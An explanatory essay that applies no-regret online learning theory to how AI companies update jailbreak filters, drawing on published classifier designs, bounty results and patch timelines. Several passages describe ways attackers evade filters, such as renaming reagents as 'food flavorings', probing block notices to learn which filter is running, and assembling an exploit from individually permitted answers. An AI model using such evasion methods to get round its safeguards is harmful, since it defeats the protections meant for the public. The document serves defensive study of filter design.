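# What regret guarantees promise when jailbreakers adapt to the moderator

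## The moderator's problem as a repeated game

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that allows, blocks or escalates requests to an AI model, or the model's answers. Companies run one alongside the model because the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails. Some users write jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get answers that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The moderator is whoever chooses, deploys and updates the filter. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the moderator has to keep choosing a filter, finding out about some of its mistakes, and choosing again.

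Online learning theory, a field between computer science and statistics, studies decision makers in this position, including those whose inputs come from an opponent. Its best-known results are "no-regret" guarantees, a term with an exact meaning much narrower than the ordinary English suggests.

### What a filter does and how it errs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A first classifier, which uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more. Only the second can refuse. Both evaluate the answer together with its prompt. Testers had beaten an earlier version, which evaluated answers in isolation, by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

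A filter can err by letting harm through or by refusing a legitimate request. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such filters, gives the usual measures of these errors. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe content classified as safe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe content classified as unsafe. Suppose a filter receives 200 jailbreaks and 100,000 legitimate requests in a day. If it misses 50 jailbreaks and refuses 1,000 legitimate requests, its false negative rate is 25% and its false positive rate is 1%.

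If a filter refuses everything that scores above some threshold, lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also turns away more honest users. This tradeoff within one filter may not hold between systems. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between missed jailbreaks and refusals of honest users, so the moderator has to count both.

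### The game, step by step

The theory strips the moderator's work down to a game of T rounds. Each round runs as follows.

1. The moderator picks a filter from a menu of candidates.
2. Inputs arrive, from attackers and ordinary users alike.
3. The filter's mistakes on those inputs cost the moderator a loss, a number between 0 and 1.
4. The moderator sees some feedback about the loss.
5. The moderator uses the feedback to update the filter, that is, to pick again from the menu.

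Textbooks often have the adversary move first. In Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the adversary assigns a loss to every option, and then the algorithm picks one. The order doesn't matter as long as the adversary can't see the algorithm's upcoming choice. A more questionable assumption in the basic theory is that the set of options is fixed before the first round, since a real moderator retrains the filter and so adds options that did not exist last month. The set could include every filter that retraining might produce, but it would then be enormous.

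The moderator has to choose how to combine false positives and false negatives into one loss, because the theory doesn't specify this. One option is the share of requests that the filter got wrong, which on the day described above was 1,050 out of 100,200, or about 0.0105. Jailbreaks are so rare in the traffic that missing all 200 would have raised this loss only to 0.0120. Another option is to give the false negative rate a weight of 0.8 and the false positive rate a weight of 0.2. The day's loss is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.202, and it would have been 0.802 if the filter had missed every jailbreak. Both losses stay between 0 and 1, so the same theorems cover both, but a moderator who uses the first could get an excellent guarantee for a loss that barely reflects the harm from missed jailbreaks.

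*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives each post on a social platform its own score, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The platform incurs a loss when it keeps a harmful post or removes a benign one, and keeping a vicious post adds more to the loss than keeping an unpleasant one.

The moderator may also randomise. Suppose the menu holds two filters. Filter A catches jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character but misses requests written in cipher, and filter B does the reverse. If the moderator follows a fixed rule, an attacker who knows it can work out tomorrow's filter and send what it misses, causing a loss of 1 every day. If a fair coin toss picks the filter each morning, the attacker has to guess, and the loss averages 1/2. Guarantees for randomised moderators therefore usually concern expected loss. When attackers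 react to the moderator, the expectation must be taken over both the moderator's and the attackers' random choices, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) makes explicit.

The moderator's total loss means little on its own. A loss of twenty over a hundred days is good if every other filter would have lost sixty, and poor if one would have lost two. The theory therefore compares the moderator's total with that of a comparator, an alternative course of action. Lykouris and Weng start with an all-knowing comparator that keeps every benign post and removes every harmful one, then weaken it to respect the limited time of human reviewers, since otherwise no real policy could keep up. Most of the theory uses a less demanding comparator, the single filter on the menu that would have done best if the moderator had kept it for all T rounds.

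"No regret" means that the moderator's excess over the comparator's total is sublinear, or grows more slowly than T, so the average excess per round tends to zero. The moderator need not match the comparator. An excess of √T qualifies, because although it grows from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a round. An excess of T/10 does not qualify, because the average stays at 0.1 a round.

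### What the moderator gets to see

Under full feedback, the moderator learns after each round what every filter on the menu would have lost. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time but can look up at the end of the day how all the others did. A moderator can approximate this by logging the day's traffic, paying people to label it, and running every candidate filter over it. Cunningham and colleagues did part of this when they ran their new system in "shadow" on production traffic, which shows how often a filter would flag something before it is allowed to block anything. Someone still has to judge which of those flags were right.

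Bandit feedback is much more limited, because the moderator learns only the loss of the filter in use. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about the others. A company that deletes conversations for privacy and keeps only daily totals of incidents and upheld complaints is in roughly the same position, because it knows how today's filter did but has no conversations on which to test another.

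With censored feedback, the filter judges single inputs and may abstain instead of calling one safe or unsafe. The moderator learns the true label only when the filter does not abstain. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, mention content moderation as an application where abstaining could trigger a cautious default. If that default is to refuse, the moderator never learns whether the doubtful request was innocent. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses the same feedback rule.

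E-mail has an older version of the problem. A spam filter's mistakes in the inbox come to light, because the user sees the junk and reports it. Good mail in the spam folder mostly stays there unread, as Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, point out. (The name "apple tasting" fits because only the apples one bites into reveal whether they were good.)

What the moderator fails to see depends on what happens when it abstains, and escalating to a person reverses the pattern. In Lykouris and Weng's model, only posts sent to human reviewers get labels, and the labels arrive late because the reviewers have a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses the same arrangement for questions that a language model hands to human experts. A guarantee for a filter that refuses when in doubt therefore does not automatically apply to one that escalates. Most moderators probably have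 careful labels for a small sample and complaints for the rest.

### How much of the past attackers use

In the theory, the adversary is whatever produces the inputs, including the many users who wish no harm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the adversary's whole plan as a list of loss functions $f_1, \ldots, f_T$, fixed before the first round. The function $f_t$ takes all the moderator's choices so far, $x_1, \ldots, x_t$, and returns the loss of round $t$. Planning ahead does not limit the adversary, because the plan can hold an instruction for every possible history. Adversaries differ in how much of the history their functions use.

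An oblivious adversary uses none of it. The loss of round $t$ depends on the current filter $x_t$ alone, whatever the moderator did earlier:

$$f_t(h, x_t) = f_t(h', x_t)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are any two records of the moderator's earlier choices. Someone who collects 500 jailbreaks before a model's launch, and sets a script to send five a day, is oblivious. The script may do plenty of damage, but no decision of the moderator changes what it sends.

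A memory-bounded adversary responds only to the current filter and the $m$ filters before it. Attackers who test prompts on yesterday's filter and send today whatever got through have $m = 1$. The adversary need not be malicious, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues include switching costs in the same category. If every change of filter forces developers who build on the model to retest their products, today's loss depends on whether today's filter differs from yesterday's, so $m = 1$ here too.

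An adaptive adversary with no further restriction may base its choices on the moderator's entire history. For example, a group could record every refusal from launch day onward and still be using that record three years later. Past decisions can also change the traffic without any deliberate attack. One of Slivkins's examples is an algorithm that selects news articles and so attracts some readers and repels others. Similarly, a filter that refuses too many honest requests in its first month could drive those users away permanently, leaving traffic in which jailbreaks make up a larger share.

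Chase and Mehalel note that anyone can simulate a deterministic learner in advance. So if the moderator never randomises, an attacker who knows its update rule can fix every input before the first round and cause as many mistakes as one who watches and reacts along the way.

### A request or a day

We have not yet defined a round. The theory of abstention usually treats each input as a round, and Lykouris and Weng have one post arrive in each period. If each request to a chatbot is a round, T gets very large. OpenAI had more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so one request from each would make more than a billion rounds.

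Moderators use the same filter for many requests. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retraining the filter against a new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks by hand, and takes 16 to 24 hours with an automated system. So a round is a period under one filter, such as a day, and its loss is the total over that period.

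Consider a service that handles a million requests a day for a year and may change its filter every midnight.

| | One request per round | One day per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the year, T | 365,000,000 | 365 |
| Memory m of attackers who draw on the past week | 7,000,000 | 7 |
| Memory m of attackers who start afresh with each day's filter | up to 999,999 | 0 |

Counting rounds in requests instead of days can make a guarantee look far better than it is. If the moderator's excess over the comparator is √T after T rounds, the average over a year is about 0.05 per round when rounds are days and about 0.00005 when they are requests. The second figure applies only if the moderator can revise its choice after every request. A threshold that software adjusts after each labelled request might meet that condition. A filter that engineers replace every midnight does not, because its moderator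 makes 365 decisions a year however many requests arrive.

Suppose attackers start afresh with each day's filter. During the day they probe the filter, find a gap and exploit it, so each request depends heavily on what happened before it. If each day counts as one round, these attackers are still oblivious, because yesterday's filter has no effect on what they do today. The day's loss function includes their reaction, since the loss for filter B already accounts for what attackers would do to B. This means the log doesn't provide full feedback. If A ran today, the log holds attacks that people shaped against A, and running B over those attacks doesn't measure what B would have lost.

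### The loss of a filter that never ran

An example with two filters shows why attackers' adaptation matters for the comparator. Filter A misses ciphers but catches role-play, and filter B does the reverse. Each round is one day, and each miss adds 1 to the moderator's loss. Attackers send nothing on the first day, and on every later day they send whatever the previous day's filter missed. If the moderator alternates between A and B, the filter in use catches every attack, and the total loss after 100 days is 0.

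The comparator is the best single filter kept throughout, and its loss can be calculated in two ways. One is to run B over the log. B would have missed the role-play attacks, which appear on 49 of the 100 days, so its total loss is 49, compared with 50 for A. The other is to work out what would have happened if B had been in place from the start. Attackers would have exploited the same gap every day from the second day on, and B's total loss would have been 99.

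In this example the moderator beats both figures, so its record looks good whichever one we choose. With other attackers, the choice can determine whether a moderator's record looks good or bad. What, then, does a proof that a filter's update rule has "no regret" guarantee the moderator?

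## How deployed filters are updated and how attackers respond

What regret guarantees promise depends on what attackers do and what moderators can see. Companies publish a lot about the tests they commission but very little about real attacks.

### A production filter in detail

The filter that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a linear probe. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful text. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, the developers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the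 scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the filter.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained for the task from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if positive scores indicate harm and the probe gives 2 while the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cutoff at zero, the answer would continue. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

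In December 2025 the developers ran this system in shadow mode on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. On a service with a million requests a day, the probe would send 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would flag 500 for refusal. Some of the 500 would presumably be real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The figures don't measure how many attacks are among the other 999,500 requests.

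Anthropic offered outside testers bounties for finding attacks that its filters missed. Each tester tried to find one prompting strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer succeeded if it met at least half as many criteria as one from an unguarded model. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $35,000. Testers had sample questions and checklists to practise with, and they paid nothing for their attempts.

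The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that many of them used scripts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues had tested three earlier designs in a similar way.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
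|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because it rests on a single finding. If the oldest and newest systems were equally weak and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the newest would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time. The developers also changed the reward terms and replaced four of the eight questions along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

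The bounty testers missed some attacks. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, for the two-stage design without a probe. The developers also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifiers work.

### Tests of newer systems

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with filters against hacking as well as weapons. According to SC Media, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task.

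Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, covers tests by three outside firms. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known software flaws and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone.

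In four sessions, however, Trajectory's testers did obtain an exploit. They used Fable 5.1's answers to requests that Anthropic's policy permits, together with help from a weaker model. The filter had judged each of those requests correctly under its own rules. A loss that adds up errors request by request would therefore be zero for these sessions, even though they ended in the outcome the filter exists to prevent.

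Government testers have had more success. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found weaknesses in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But the expert effort needed to break the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied.

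OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse more reliably. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set is fixed, it amounts to an oblivious adversary, so the 91.5% is a poor guide to how often Astra refuses people who adjust their prompts to it.

### Testing the filter before the attempt that matters

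Anyone with an account can send requests to a deployed filter and see which ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users receive a notice when the filter blocks a request, and a weaker model answers instead. Honest users need that notice to understand why the answer got worse, but an attacker can use it to find the filter's boundary.

A moderator can hide the fact that it has intervened. Willison (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 launched with a restriction on using the model to develop competing AI systems, and that Anthropic designed this restriction to weaken answers without telling the user. Blocks on hacking and biology remained visible.

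Anthropic runs its own tests with an automated attacker that probes the filter. The attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times, receives feedback on which calls the filter blocked, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against this attacker.

Different users may also face different filters. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. Someone who probes from one account and attacks from another may therefore meet a different filter from the one they tested, possibly a more lenient one.

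So if each request counts as a round, it is unrealistic to treat attackers as oblivious. If each day counts as a round instead, their probing can fall within a single round, as the previous section explained, but only if they start afresh with each day's filter. There are no public figures on how many attempts real attackers make, how many accounts they use, or how often a ban interrupts them.

### Whether jailbreaks persist and spread

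Attackers can reuse old jailbreaks. Developers evidently worry about this, since OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Attackers can also improve a jailbreak that has stopped working well. Anthropic reports that an automated system built by American and British government testers refined a less effective jailbreak, step by step, into an effective universal one.

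Some jailbreak discoveries become public quickly. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have broken it, although SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Other findings go to the developer privately, through bounties and government testing.

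Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity takes this difference into account. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

An archive of jailbreaks lengthens the attackers' memory, m. People who reuse jailbreaks that worked months ago are responding to filters the moderator has since replaced, so it would be wrong to assume that m is one day for them. It is hard to tell how wrong, because there are no public data on how long a jailbreak usually keeps working or how many people use it.

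### How quickly moderators patch

The best-documented patch followed a report from Amazon. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

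By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The patch took at most 18 days from the government's order, with engineers under unusual pressure, and it made the filter refuse more harmless requests in routine coding. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of the service.

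Reducing false alarms took longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, and loosened it only in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

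Both changes took much longer than the 16 to 24 hours that Sangfor's automated retraining needs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that its bounties on biological weapons ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026 and covered three generations of production classifiers, or roughly one every seven weeks. If each generation is a round, a year has only seven or eight rounds. A total excess of √T over the comparator then averages more than 0.35 per round, compared with 0.05 when the moderator revises its choice daily. Companies can also adjust thresholds between retrainings, so the number of decisions may be higher, but they don't publish it.

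It is less clear whether patches keep working. The 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. The roadmap's October 2026 update suggests that new attacks can still succeed after retraining. Anthropic built an automated attacker and ran it against the same three generations of classifiers, with eight bounty questions for each. In all 24 combinations, it matched or beat the best human submission in 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months. Without the fuller account that Anthropic has promised, it is hard to tell whether the later generations were any more difficult to break.

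Some gaps may be impossible to patch. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak can get a higher rating if it exploits a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to fix. The repair-based guarantees discussed later depend on how common such gaps are.

The moderator can also change what counts as a mistake. In June, Anthropic treated Amazon's technique for finding vulnerabilities as a bypass, even though Anthropic considered the work routine and defensive. By September, it allowed every user of Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A total loss for June to September would therefore combine days scored under different rules.

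### Learning about missed harm

The moderator has a record of each request the filter blocks, but someone has to search for successful jailbreaks, because they look like ordinary conversations among millions of others.

Anthropic looks for attacks through offline monitoring, bounties and threat intelligence, all of which its February 2026 risk report lists among its safeguards. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 customers must also let the company keep their data for 30 days. This gives investigators some time to search it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

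These cases show that the moderator finds out about some misuse, but not what share of it. Much of the work still needs people. Anthropic's roadmap targets January 2027 for a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement.

A random audit would give an unbiased estimate of missed harm, but it would require a lot of reading. In the previous section's example, the filter let through 99,050 requests in a day, 50 of them jailbreaks, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 requests, on average, to find one miss. A reliable estimate would take many times that number. The real filter's much lower refusal rate would not make the reviewer's task easier.

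Curated test sets are cheaper. Fable 5.1's filter achieved a nearly perfect score on Anthropic's collection of harmful hacking requests. But a collection contains only the kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of, so it can't test a filter against new jailbreaks, which matter because nobody anticipated them.

Sometimes the filter isn't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A better rule for choosing among filters would not have helped, because no filter was screening those chats.

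Real feedback is less informative than most of the theory's models assume. The moderator gets labels for what it flags, what investigators uncover and what testers report, often after a delay. None of these is a random sample of what the filter let through, and no large developer's false negative rate on live traffic is public.

### What an attack costs

Breaking a good filter takes time. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four jailbreaks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. On the system with one classifier for the whole exchange, the only such jailbreak took 100 hours. Even if the one high-risk finding on the final system had earned the full $35,000, that would be only about $20 per hour of all the testers' combined time.

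Jailbreaks may also lower the quality of the answers attackers get. Two attacks on the oldest design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss seems to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

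Automation means defenders can rely less on attacks taking people a long time. Anthropic's automated attacker took a day or two to get results that had taken bounty hunters weeks or months. It presumably used a lot of computing power, but the company has not said how much.

Whether the time and money a jailbreak takes will deter an attacker depends on what else the attacker could use. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report, every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Few people would spend 30 hours on a jailbreak to get something that a weaker model provides without one. A state weapons programme that wants help only the strongest model can give has far more reason to continue, and can pay for the staff and computing.

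There are no public data on when real attackers give up. Bounty hunters do stop, but they can move on to an easier target that pays just as well, so their behaviour is a poor guide to when an attacker who needs one particular answer would give up.

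## What a standard no-regret bound promises

External regret is the moderator's total loss minus what the best single filter would have lost on the inputs that actually arrived. Most theorems about "regret" concern this quantity. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a formula for it. If $x_t$ is the filter the moderator used in round $t$, and $\ell_t(y)$ is the loss of filter $y$ on that round's inputs, the external regret after T rounds is

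$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y)$$

Suppose the moderator lost 30 over 100 rounds, and on the same log filter A would have lost 25 and filter B 40. The external regret is 30 − 25 = 5. It can also be negative, because a moderator who switches at the right moments can lose less than any one filter used throughout. In the first section, the moderator who alternated between two filters lost nothing, while the better filter would have lost 49 on the same log, so the moderator's external regret was −49.

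Anyone with a fully labelled log can calculate external regret, which makes it convenient.

### How Hedge chooses a filter

Hedge is the best-known algorithm for keeping external regret small. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted it from a rule by Littlestone and Warmuth that multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on performance. With N filters to choose from, Hedge works as follows.

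1. Set every filter's running total of losses, $L_a$, to zero.
2. At the start of each round, give filter $a$ the weight $e^{-\eta L_a}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability, and draw one filter at random with those probabilities.
4. After the round, find out what every filter would have lost, and add it to that filter's running total.

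If filter A's total loss so far is 20, filter B's is 30 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the weights are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-3}$. Hedge then picks A with probability 73%. A larger learning rate would raise that probability. Step 4 needs full feedback.

The expected external regret of Hedge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

and the learning rate that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, gives

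$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, W. It starts at N, because every weight starts at 1. If the moderator's expected loss in a round is p, the new W is at most the old W times $e^{-\eta p + \eta^2/8}$. After T rounds, W is therefore at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, where L is the moderator's expected total loss. W is also at least the best filter's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that filter's total loss. Combining these two inequalities and solving for $L - L^*$ gives the bound.

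This argument holds whatever the reason for the losses, whether someone planned them years ahead or chose them maliciously the night before.

### How large the bound is

With 10 filters and 1,000,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,073 extra losses, or roughly 0.001 per round. No algorithm can do much better. If a separate fair coin flip sets each filter's loss to 0 or 1 in every round, any algorithm loses 500,000 on average. The best of the ten filters will, by chance, lose about 770 fewer on average, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below about 770.

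The size of the menu has little effect on the bound. Going from ten filters to a billion only triples it, to about 3,219, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of N. Running a billion filters over the log would take far more computation than running ten, though. *Robust Online Learning* (2026), which still uses the standard bound as a black box, points out that the items on the menu can change in response to the adversary. One item could be whichever filter last week's retraining produced, which partly answers the worry that a real moderator's options don't all exist on the first day.

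The number of rounds matters much more. These are the bounds for ten filters with the kinds of round discussed earlier.

| One round is | Rounds | Bound on external regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, out of a million | 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.001 |
| One day, for a year | 365 | 20.5 | 0.056 |
| One generation of classifiers, for a year | 8 | 3.0 | 0.38 |

The last row is nearly useless, since a loss can't exceed 1 anyway. A company that changes its classifier every seven weeks would need decades to get a useful guarantee from the theorem.

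All of these figures assume full feedback. With bandit feedback, the moderator sees only the loss of the filter in use. For this case the textbook describes a variant of Hedge called EXP3, which divides the observed loss by the probability of having picked that filter and records zero for every other filter. If a filter has a one-in-ten chance of being picked and would lose 0.5 every day, EXP3 records a loss of 5 on the days it runs and 0 on the rest. These estimates are right on average but very noisy. EXP3's bound is $\sqrt{2TN \ln N}$, about 130 for ten filters over 365 days. A moderator who keeps only daily totals could lose an average of about 0.36 a day more than the best filter and still be within the guarantee.

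### What survives when attackers adapt

One guarantee about the moderator's own loss holds however the attackers behave. Freund and Schapire (1996) derive it in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* by treating each round as a play of the same game, with a fixed table of losses. The moderator picks a row, the attackers pick a column, and the entry is the moderator's loss. Here is the table for the two filters from the first section.

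| | Role-play attack | Cipher attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 1 |
| Filter B | 1 | 0 |

If the moderator uses A with probability p, its average loss is p against a cipher attack and 1 − p against a role-play attack. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are 1/2. This is the minimax value of the game, the lowest average loss that the moderator can guarantee by randomising, whatever the attackers do.

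The guarantee takes three steps. Call the minimax value v.

1. By definition, some random mixture of filters has an expected loss of at most v against every attack. Against the attacks that actually arrived over T rounds, it would have lost at most vT in total.
2. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the losses of its filters, so at least one filter did no worse than the mixture. The best single filter therefore also lost at most vT on those attacks.
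3. Hedge loses at most $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ more than the best single filter. Dividing by T gives

$$\text{average expected loss} \le v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With two filters and a year of daily rounds, the last term is about 0.03, so the average loss is at most 0.53.

This still holds when attackers adapt, because step 1 covers every possible attack, including those chosen after studying the moderator. Freund and Schapire even let the opponent see the moderator's current probabilities before choosing. They assume nothing about what the opponent wants, and *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), the later journal article on the algorithm, describes its bounds as holding "for any opponent".

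Freund and Schapire give three reasons for learning rather than calculating the best mixture once and using it forever, and all three apply to a moderator. The moderator may not know the table, the table may be too large to solve, or the opponent may be less hostile than the worst case. For example, if 90% of the attacks turn out to be role-play, Hedge moves towards filter A and ends up losing about 0.1 a round, whereas the fixed half-and-half mixture keeps losing 0.5.

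The strength of the guarantee depends on the loss table. If attackers discover a third kind of jailbreak that both filters miss, the minimax value rises to 1 and the guarantee becomes empty. If engineers add a filter C that catches everything but refuses enough honest users to cause a loss of 0.4 a round, the value falls to 0.4. Choosing well among filters can't push the worst-case loss below the minimax value for the available filters, so most of the protection has to come from the people who build them.

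### Attackers must not see the draw

The results above assume that the attackers choose each attack without knowing which filter the moderator has just drawn. Suppose the moderator flips a fair coin to choose between filters A and B, and that a cipher gets past only A and a role-play prompt gets past only B. If the attackers choose before seeing the result, the average loss is 0.5. If they see it first, they can always send the attack that gets past the chosen filter, and the average loss is 1. Over 1,000 rounds the moderator then loses 1,000, while the better filter would have lost at most 500 against the same attacks. Regret is therefore at least half the number of rounds, so the regret guarantee fails too.

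Pokutta and Xu's *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) calls an opponent "anticipatory" if it can use the learner's current random draw. They wrote the paper because published work had missed the distinction between opponents who can do this and those who can't. One published theorem would imply that a certain procedure had nearly solved a small optimisation problem that has no solution. The procedure chose at random, and the other side then responded to the actual choice, which the theory behind the theorem doesn't allow.

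A moderator could publish its code, its weights and its whole history without losing the regret guarantee, provided that the next draw stays secret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) states the usual convention, in which an adaptive adversary knows all past draws but not the current one, and notes that Hedge has sublinear regret against such an adversary. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) also lets the adversary read the algorithm's internal state, and the standard method's regret is still on the order of $\sqrt{T \log N}$.

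An adversary who knows a moderator's rule can predict every choice if the moderator never randomises. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows how this leads to high regret for any deterministic rule. In each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the filter the moderator is about to pick and 0 to the others, so the moderator loses T over T rounds. The losses of all N filters also add up to T, so the best filter loses at most T/N. With ten filters and a million rounds, the regret is at least 900,000.

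In some problems, an algorithm can avoid randomising by outputting the weighted average of its experts' predictions instead of following one expert drawn at random. Pokutta and Xu point out that such an algorithm keeps its guarantee even against an anticipatory opponent. This helps when the prediction is a number, such as the chance of rain, and the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. A filter has to either allow or block a request, so the moderator can't use an average of A's and B's votes.

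The premise is hard to meet in deployment if the moderator draws a filter only once a day. The service tells users when it has blocked them, so an attacker can send one cipher prompt and one role-play prompt in the morning to learn which filter is running. After that, nearly every attack for the rest of the day gets through.

We could instead treat the whole day as one round and include the attackers' morning probing in its loss, as the first section did. Hedge's regret bound then holds again, but it guarantees very little because each filter would lose about 1 on any day it ran. The best fixed filter therefore loses about 1 a day, and the minimax value of this new game is close to 1.

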